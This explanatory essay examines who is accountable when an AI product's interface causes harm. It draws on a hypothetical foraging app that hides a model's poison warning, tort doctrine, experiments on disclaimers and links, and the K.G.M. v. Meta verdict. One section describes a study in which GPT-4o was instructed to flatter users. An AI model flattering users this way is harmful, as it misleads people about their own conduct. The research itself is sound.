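# Who is accountable when an AI product's interface, rather than its model, causes harm

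## What counts as an interface choice, and who makes it

An AI product consists mainly of a trained model, which produces answers, and an interface, through which people receive them. The interface includes wording, layout, warnings, default settings, voice and buttons. Either part can contribute to harm, and different companies often build them. Most legal and ethical rules for deciding who is accountable for a harmful product are older than products built this way.

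Suppose Company M trains a plant-recognition model and licenses it to other businesses. Company A builds a foraging app on it. When someone photographs a plant, the model returns the plant's name and the words "72% likely edible, do not eat without expert confirmation". The app's code keeps the name, discards the rest and draws a green tick. A shop chain offers the app under its own brand. A customer photographs a poisonous plant, sees the tick, eats the plant and ends up in hospital.

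The model did roughly what anyone could ask of it. Its answer included a warning, and if its percentages are accurate, 28 of every 100 plants that get this answer are not edible. The customer saw neither the percentage nor the warning. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "uncertainty laundering", where a weakly supported output loses its signs of uncertainty as it is turned into a polished product.

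### Weights, system prompt and interface

Company M controls the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to a given input. If the model's output had rated the plant 99% safe, the search for a cause would start with the weights. Company A controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model before the user's message, usually without showing them to the user. If A had written "reply with the plant's name and one word, edible or poisonous", the model would have left out the caveat because of A's instruction, with its weights unchanged. In the case described, though, the full warning reached A's software and the display code discarded it, which makes the omission an interface choice.

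An investigator could tell these apart fairly easily by sending the photograph to the model with no system prompt, then with A's system prompt, then through the app, and noting the step at which the warning disappears. The test works only if somebody kept the versions of the model, prompt and app that were running at the time.

Many safety evaluations leave out the interface. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, point out that audits of decision aids change the inputs and watch the outputs, while safety benchmarks for language models check whether the model avoids undesirable content. Company M's model could pass both, because neither tests the screen. Their review of 27 articles sorts harmful AI interface designs into four groups: conventional dark patterns (designs that steer users into choices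 they would not otherwise make, to the company's benefit), human-like features, misleading or missing explanations, and a lack of friction. The green tick falls into the last two groups. They judge whether a design is harmful by its effect, whatever the designer intended, so A's wish for a clean screen would be no defence under their definition.

EU law similarly distinguishes the model from the product. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component that becomes an AI system only when other components are added, "such as for example a user interface".

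In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, partly because of how the ship's display was designed. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that investigators found no fault in the software or hardware. But the display didn't show how fast a target was climbing or descending, so during combat the crew had to work this out in their heads or on paper from readings taken at different moments. They thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. The display was probably not the only cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) puts more weight on overconfidence in the ship's Aegis defence system, citing two nearby warships that had identified the aircraft correctly but did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s reading.

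### Where the line blurs

Tone is hard to classify as a feature of either the interface or the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers rarely program human-like cues into a model, which instead picks them up from training on human-written text. Yet Company A could get much of the same effect in a minute by putting "sound like an experienced forager" in the system prompt, and it could also choose the voice that reads the answer aloud. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes warmth and memory of past conversations as products of design and tuning. None of these features necessarily deceives anyone on its own, but together they invite users to treat the system as someone who cares about them.

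Over time, user ratings make interface choices harder to separate from model choices. Suppose Company A puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the green tick. People standing in a field appreciate a quick, definite answer, and someone harmed by a wrong one may be in hospital and never rate it. If A passes the ratings to Company M and M trains on them, A's buttons will have changed M's weights, and the next model may hedge less. Ibrahim and colleagues describe such feedback loops as a general feature of adaptive systems, and OpenAI trained a 2025 update of its GPT-4o model partly on ratings from ChatGPT users.

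*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that once another company fine-tunes a model, adapts it or builds it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly trace each behaviour to the company responsible for it. That seems right for a warm tone with several sources, but too strong for the green tick, because A's own logs could show that A received a warning and didn't pass it on.

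### Four roles

Four parties stand between the training of the model and the poisoning.

| Role | In the foraging case | What it decides | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Company M | The weights and the licence terms | What the app's screen looks like |
| Application builder | Company A | The system prompt and the interface | How the model fails on unusual plants |
| Deployer | The shop chain | Whether to offer the app, to whom and with what advice | That the model ever gave a warning |
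| User | The customer | Whether to eat the plant | Almost all of the above |

One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also designs the app. Writers divide the roles differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) has only a developer, a deployer and a user. Its deployer adapts the model for a particular purpose, which would put Company A and the shop chain in the same role. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, separates the supplier of the implicated component, the provider that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer that uses it under its own authority. Under its coding rules, the foraging customer would probably be classed as the deployer, under "personal use". Separating the builder from the deployer helps with interface harms, because the shop chain put its name on the tick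 but did not design it.

Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own plans best but may never hear of failures found earlier in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for each company's limited view beyond its own contractual partners. The shop chain has a contract with A and perhaps none with M. It could test the app for a month without learning that a percentage existed.

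### Why people follow the tick

Overreliance means accepting or acting on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A hurried forager may follow the app's tick despite having doubts about the app, while another may trust it completely and eat nothing.

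They sort the causes of overreliance into three groups. Some are in the model, such as confident phrasing and flattery. Others are in the system around it, such as explanations, layout and friction. Experiments that change the display but not the model suggest that these features can shift reliance on their own. The rest are in the user, who may be tired, inexperienced or inclined to trust machines. The poisoned customer clearly overrelied, since a 72% chance does not justify eating a wild plant. But "overreliance" suggests carelessness, and the app withheld that number, so it is hard to call the customer careless for ignoring it.

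Automation bias is the narrower tendency of people who oversee an automated system to follow it when it is wrong. Suppose the shop employs an adviser who approves a plant because the app shows a tick, without opening the field guide on the counter. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task, and 39 of 40 followed incorrect automated directions despite contrary evidence they could have checked. This was a laboratory task with simple gauges, so the figure will not carry over to foragers or doctors, but the result suggests that having a person check the system is a weak safeguard by itself.

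### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong for which an injured person can sue for compensation. Tort rules differ between countries and US states, and what follows covers only the rules they broadly share.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take. The customer would argue that a careful app maker does not delete a warning about poison, and perhaps that a careful shop chain tests a product before putting its brand on it.

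A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, as opposed to a fault in making one item. Every copy of the app has the same tick, so this is a design question. US courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, or whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. As an alternative, Company A could have shown the sentence it had received, at almost no cost.

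Failure to warn is a claim that the maker did not adequately tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The foraging case is awkward because Company M did give a warning, but to Company A. Courts sometimes accept a warning to a knowledgeable business customer in place of one to the final user, and M would rely on that. The customer would reply that M could easily have foreseen an app with a simplified screen, and could have made displaying the warning a condition of the licence.

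Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for one harm among the parties at fault by percentage. Suppose the customer loses $100,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to Company A, 20% to the shop chain, 10% to Company M and 10% to the customer, who ignored a line about expert advice in the terms of use. The court deducts the customer's share, leaving $90,000. Where each defendant owes only its own percentage, Company A owes $60,000. If A is bankrupt, the customer gets only $30,000, from the other two. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $90,000 from any one defendant, most likely the shop chain, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

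The choice between those two rules matters for AI products because the company that designed the interface may be the smallest and poorest in the chain. Joint and several liability protects the customer if that company can't pay, but it does so by making a richer company pay for a screen it did not design. The percentages are also hard to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when one company supplies data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, each one's contribution is difficult to prove under existing doctrine.

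### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Dividing blame among many contributors is an older problem in ethics. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible, and a later restatement, *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), applies two tests to each person: whether their act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

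Both tests limit the excuses available in the foraging case. "If we hadn't simplified the screen, a rival would have" fails as an excuse because every rival could say the same, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and for Thompson it fails if the person should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. Company M therefore could not plead ignorance of the green tick if it should have expected some licensee to cut the caveat.

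Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates it for machine learning, where a ready-made model is already the work of many people before anyone builds on it. The paper identifies a gap between a developer's general purposes and a builder's specific ones, and suggests that the developer may share the blame if it left the intended use vague. It also treats tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. Real cases are messier than the foraging one. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and bad interface design among the causes. Any one of these alone might not have been fatal.

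When many people contribute to an interface, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the harm it causes. Blame can also fall on the person closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

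One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident, so they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Headlines blamed "human error". Elish remarks that this phrase usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the aircraft's nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct this by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

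Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not theories of legal liability, and accepts that not every accident fits the pattern. In the Therac-25 case, blame went to the manufacturer. Still, the poisoned forager is an obvious candidate for blame, because "customer ate wild plant without checking" is a simpler story than one about discarded text, and a line in the terms of use would support it.

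### Blame, liability and answering questions

"Who is accountable?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ. The first is moral responsibility, or who deserves blame. On most accounts, people deserve blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, could have known about it and were free to act otherwise. A designer at Company A who argued for keeping the warning deserves little blame, and the manager who overruled the designer deserves more.

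Legal liability concerns who must pay or face another legal penalty. It usually falls on companies, and in some product cases it does not require proof that anyone was careless. The amount owed need not be proportional to blame. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, notes that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation. The shop chain might have to pay all the compensation under joint and several liability, even if it deserves a fifth of the blame or less.

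A duty to explain one's conduct is separate from these. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator or a parliament. A food-safety regulator with the right powers could require Company M to produce its licence terms and Company A to produce its design records even if nobody had proved fault and no customer had fallen ill.

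## Experiments in which the interface changed and the model did not

If the green tick caused the poisoning, the customer would have acted differently with another screen. Nobody can rerun that day to check, but researchers can take one set of AI answers, randomly assign people to different screens, and count how many in each group act on wrong answers. Because every group gets the same answers, any difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the screen.

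The better studies measure how often people accept the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, because an interface that made people ignore the AI altogether would score well if only accepted wrong answers were counted. Some interface experiments change the model's words as well as the display, for example by rewriting the answer or altering the system prompt, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of the display.

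### Links and highlighting

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each came with an answer from a fictional system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared the answers in advance and varied whether each one had an explanation and whether it had clickable links to sources. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

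Adding links to a bare answer, without changing the answer itself, cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not, but careful people may simply be more likely to click.

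These links were real and mostly accurate, unlike those in some AI products. Some participants took the presence of links alone as a sign of credibility, so invented or irrelevant links could lead people to accept more wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted wrong answers so often.

The evidence is mixed for displaying the model's uncertainty, a possible fix for the foraging app. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw a single uncertainty score, a third saw a diagram that scored each reasoning step, and a fourth saw red shading on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web.

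The red shading marked doubtful words, yet it raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. People who saw the diagram opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That interpretation seems generous, since none of the displays made people more accurate. With only 48 people per group, the rise in agreement might not hold up in a larger study. The scores were also calculated differently for each display, and the diagram turned the answer into a set of arguments, so only the single score and the shading left the text unchanged.

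Shading had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested 400 people on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and on estimating how many beans were in a jar. On the LSAT questions, shading uncertain words cut the rate at which people switched to wrong advice from 56% to 38%. These participants had already given their own answer before seeing the AI's, and every page of advice reminded them what the colours meant. Either might explain why the two experiments had different results. A company that adds shading to its product therefore can't assume that users will become more cautious.

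### Disclaimers

The easiest safeguard to add is a line of text warning that the AI may be wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group had no banner, one saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and one saw a warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong and that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

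The plain disclosure had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made them less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Nor did the warnings make people feel less understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, while a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot.

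The warnings may still have had some effect. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. Participants also reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a trial closer to the foraging case, which involved a factual error rather than flattery about a personal quarrel. Researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them feedback attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnosis. Half the students saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how they took the advice.

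Bo and colleagues found an exception. They added a sentence to the AI's advice telling people to verify it, and measured how often people followed good advice relative to bad advice. On the LSAT questions, this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, where 1 would mean people could not tell good advice from bad. But each participant answered only two LSAT questions, and the ratio did not improve significantly on the jar estimates. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. A disclaimer that has little effect on users may still have legal effect.

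### When the words change too

Changing the AI's wording can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), groups of 25 people decided whether to rely on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on the AI 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". The groups were small, but a later experiment cited by Villavicencio and colleagues also found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version of the same doubt was less effective.

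Hedging can come from the model's training or from a system prompt, so these results do not isolate the interface. They are still relevant to the green tick, because display code can delete words that the model produced. Kim and colleagues made their answers without explanations by cutting the explanations out of longer answers. Including an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Earlier studies had also found that explanations can increase overreliance.

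Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included population figures showing that the country has about half of South America's people. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, an app that shortens explanations to save space could remove the sentence that would have alerted a careful reader.

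Voice is harder to study because it tends to change what the chatbot says as well as how it sounds. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. The two voices had different system prompts, which affected the content of the replies as well as the tone. The study's measures included emotional dependence, including distress at separation from the chatbot.

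The current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent, whichever version they had. But they chose how much to use it, so whatever led them to use it more may also have made them lonelier.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported less dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because voice affected the time spent, with people averaging 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide a difference. The trial does not support the claim that voice makes the average user dependent. It is weaker evidence about heavy users, since average use was only about five minutes a day.

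### Fixes that also suppress right answers

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps such as a delay or a required first guess. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), these steps reduced overreliance.

Bo and colleagues required everyone, including the comparison group, to make a first guess. The comparison group still switched to the AI's answer 56% of the time when its advice on LSAT questions was wrong, so a first guess alone doesn't stop people from following bad advice. The experiment can't show how much a guess helps, because every group made one. Bo and colleagues also tried withholding the AI's final answer and showing only the reasoning that led to it, so people had to work out the last step themselves.

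The table shows these results alongside those of Kim and colleagues, who supplied the factual questions. The LSAT and jar figures cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. In the jar task, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as acceptance, and advice counts as "wrong" if it was no better than the person's own guess.

| Change to what users saw | Task | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
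|---|---|---|---|
| Links added | Factual questions | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% |
| Explanation added | Factual questions | 78.2% → 82.8% | 67.2% → 78.2% |
| Disclaimer added | LSAT | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Uncertain words shaded | LSAT | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Final answer withheld | LSAT | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |
| Final answer withheld | Jar estimates | 85% → 57% | 91% → 67% |

Withholding the answer on the jar task prevented many errors, but it also led people to ignore a lot of good advice. Both changes were statistically significant. On the LSAT, people also accepted correct advice less often, but those decreases could be due to chance.

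An interface can affect how well people tell good advice from bad, or only how readily they accept advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured the two separately and found that a change in interaction design shifted people's threshold for accepting advice while their performance stayed the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, the displays also changed how often people followed advice but not how well they judged it. Links, at least accurate ones, seem unusual in helping people tell good advice from bad.

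### The share of errors due to one interface

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 82.8% of an AI's wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation and no links, and 68.2% when they came with links and no explanation. At those rates, if a company chose the explanation version over the links version, 146 more people out of every 1,000 shown a wrong answer would accept it. Those 146 are 17.6% of the 828 who would accept it in the explanation version, and that is the share of accepted errors attributable to the company's choice.

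The share attributable to the interface depends heavily on which alternative design it is compared with. If the company had kept the explanation and added links, people would have accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, and the attributable share would be only 7.1%. Someone suing the company would want its screen compared with the best available design, while the company would prefer a comparison with an ordinary one.

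People also accepted fewer of the right answers with the links version (73.4%) than with the explanation (78.2%). If the model is right 90% of the time, users would finish with about 721 correct answers out of 1,000 in the explanation version and 692 in the links version. If the model is right half the time, they would finish with 477 in the explanation version and 526 in the links version. The two versions break even when the model is right about 75% of the time, assuming that people's acceptance rates don't change as the model improves.

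Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equal, but a forager who rejects an edible plant misses a meal, while one who accepts a poisonous plant can end up in hospital. Company A could reasonably choose a more cautious screen even if it led users to make more mistakes overall.

### From an average to one person

If links never persuade anyone to accept an error, each of the 828 people who accepted the error in the explanation version would have had a 17.6% chance of rejecting it in the links version. But links might persuade some people to accept an error, since some of Kim and colleagues' participants found answers with links more credible.

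Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people would accept the error only in the links version. To produce the same totals, 246 people must accept it only in the explanation version, and the chance that the interface caused our person to accept the error rises to 246 out of 828, or 30%. The highest figure compatible with the totals is 38%. The experiment can't determine the true figure within this range, because nobody saw the same question in both versions.

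Civil courts commonly ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, which means a chance above 50%. If a court knew only which screen this person saw, even the highest figure would not meet that standard. The averages also come from paid participants who answered trivia questions and had no reason to fear a wrong answer, and people can accept an error without being hurt by it.

A small average effect doesn't rule out the interface as a cause of harm either, because the effect on a few people may still be large. Evidence about the individual would narrow the range. If an earlier version of the foraging app had shown the percentage, and the customer's history showed that they left a plant alone whenever the figure was below 90%, that history would be better evidence of how the green tick affected them than an average from 308 other people.

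## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: a verdict on app features

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided that the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed one user, a woman the court identified by her initials, K.G.M. The case was about social media, but AI products raise the same problem of how to separate the effect of an app's features from the effect of the material it delivers.

K.G.M. was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She also sued the companies behind TikTok and Snapchat, but they settled before the trial. Thousands of similar lawsuits were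 pending, and hers was a bellwether, an early trial that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth.

K.G.M. claimed that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, and autoplay, which starts videos without the user choosing them. She also claimed that the companies negligently failed to warn children and parents of the danger.

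Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television. Its records showed that she had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its scrolling feed of short videos, since that feature began in 2020. Before the trial, both companies also argued that any harm she suffered online came from what other people had posted, which, if true, would also have given them a legal defence.

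### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The law doesn't protect a company from liability for its own statements. It is hard to say whether Section 230 covers infinite scroll, because Meta wrote the code but the code only shows people more of users' posts.

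The First Amendment limits the power of government, including courts, to penalise speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. Meta argued that K.G.M. was suing over this kind of choice.

The best-known precedent for getting past Section 230 is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents said many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour, and that Snap should have known this. The court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the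 maker of a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anyone's messages.

*Lemmon* was an easier case than K.G.M.'s. The speed filter could encourage reckless driving even if nobody looked at the photo, whereas infinite scroll affects people by keeping them looking at posts.

### Judge Kuhl's order

The companies asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when there is no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in an order dated 5 November (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She found that a jury could reasonably conclude that the features had harmed K.G.M., but she did not decide whether they had.

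Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm even if it does so by driving a user to keep consuming harmful content. She cited *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), in which a California appeals court rejected the idea that Section 230 applies whenever the harm would not have happened without someone else's content. Her reasoning is similar to that in *Lemmon*, though her order does not cite that case and, as a state judge, she was not bound by it. She had also ruled in 2024 that Section 230 protects some features, so a plaintiff could not avoid the defence just by calling a feature "design".

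K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness, Dr Bagot, gave the opinion that such features can cause harms like hers. This evidence was enough to get the case to trial, but it was weaker than what a good interface experiment would provide. Dr Bagot addressed what the features can do to people in general. K.G.M. could describe her own experience, but she could not compare it with growing up using a version of Instagram without those features.

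Under California law, she had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. The apps did not have to be the only cause, so her home life could also be one. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had argued that her problems began before she used TikTok, but Kuhl answered that a jury could still find that TikTok made them worse.

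On the First Amendment, Kuhl distinguished features such as endless scroll from an editor's selection of material. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from how the features made people use the platforms, whatever the posts contained. Snap relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which treated a California restriction on displaying like counts as a regulation of speech. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs were suing over notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they spent on the app, not over like counts. Under her distinction, some parts of an interface could still count as protected speech.

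The companies also argued that a warning would have made no difference, since neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. Kuhl noted that K.G.M.'s expert had called for large, prominent warnings, which are different from a line in the terms. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from the TV programme *60 Minutes*, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the disclaimer experiments, in which warnings often failed to change how people used an AI's answers, don't settle whether a warning would have helped here. They tested warnings on people already using a chatbot, whereas this warning might have reached a parent deciding whether a child should have the app at all.

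Meta wanted separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl refused because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of an entire claim. The jury therefore considered the features together, so a company that wants to avoid a similar result can't tell from the verdict whether removing autoplay would be enough.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. Ten of the 12 jurors agreed, one more than required. The court had told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos.

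The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. After finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, it recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. If each company pays only its own share of both awards, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

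The 70% and 30% shares of responsibility leave none for TikTok, Snap or K.G.M.'s family. They also apply to two separate products, each designed and operated by one company. The jury did not have to divide responsibility for a single screen between a company that supplied a component and another that built the interface around it, as a jury would in the foraging case.

On 9 June, Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial. She found substantial evidence that K.G.M. was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content", according to Insurance Journal. She also denied their requests to set the verdict aside, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social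 media addiction* (2026), and both companies were to set out their arguments in later filings. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a decision on appeal could carry much more weight.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August Meta settled a separate lawsuit that state attorneys general had brought in federal court. They accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial had begun eight days earlier. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

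The settlement changes the interface for users under 18 in the participating states. Meta (2026) and PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, describe the main terms as follows.

| Feature | Setting for teenagers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | A parent can raise the limit |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6am | A parent can lift the block |
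| School-day notifications | Muted from 8am to 3pm, with exceptions such as direct messages | A parent can adjust the hours |
| Like counts | Hidden | A parent can restore them |
| Autoplay | Stays on, with a switch to turn it off | Teenager or parent |
| Personalised feed | Stays on, with a chronological alternative | Teenager or parent |

Meta must also interrupt teenagers with prompts after 15 minutes of continuous use and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Time spent on messages or on videos at least 22 minutes long does not count towards the two-hour limit.

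The settlement does little to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, the two features most prominent in K.G.M.'s testimony. Autoplay stays on unless someone turns it off, and Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objects that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. The daily limit may make infinite scroll less harmful by capping the time teens can spend scrolling, but a parent who is tired of arguing can raise the limit.

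Meta agreed to hide like counts even though *NetChoice v. Bonta* had held that California's like-count rule was not the least restrictive way to protect children's mental health. A settlement can therefore produce an interface change that a legislature might struggle to impose, although it binds only the company that signs it.

Reports of the settlement's value range from $17 billion to $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts it at "up to $17 billion" over ten years. In *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, Gioino (2026) found that the states' announcements gave different guaranteed amounts, including $12.1 billion and $12.19 billion.

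PPC Land calculated that the yearly instalments add up to $11.66 billion guaranteed and $5.02 billion conditional. Meta also owes $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million to settle older complaints about the sharing of Facebook users' data. The total is about $17.2 billion, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed. Without the $75 million, the figures round to $17.1 billion and $12.1 billion, which probably explains why the states' announcements differ.

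Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. Its list of participating states includes Texas, which the California announcement omits. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also gives a total of roughly $18 billion, which includes a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion. The guaranteed sum is the safest to quote because the rest depends on whether Meta's rivals accept comparable restrictions and the richest of them make comparable payments.

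The judge signed the settlement the same day, PPC Land reports, so accounts that describe it as awaiting approval are out of date. The settlement has little direct bearing on K.G.M.'s appeal. It leaves claims by individuals and school districts in place, and it does not set a legal standard of care for anyone outside the participating states.

### Can a court separate design from content?

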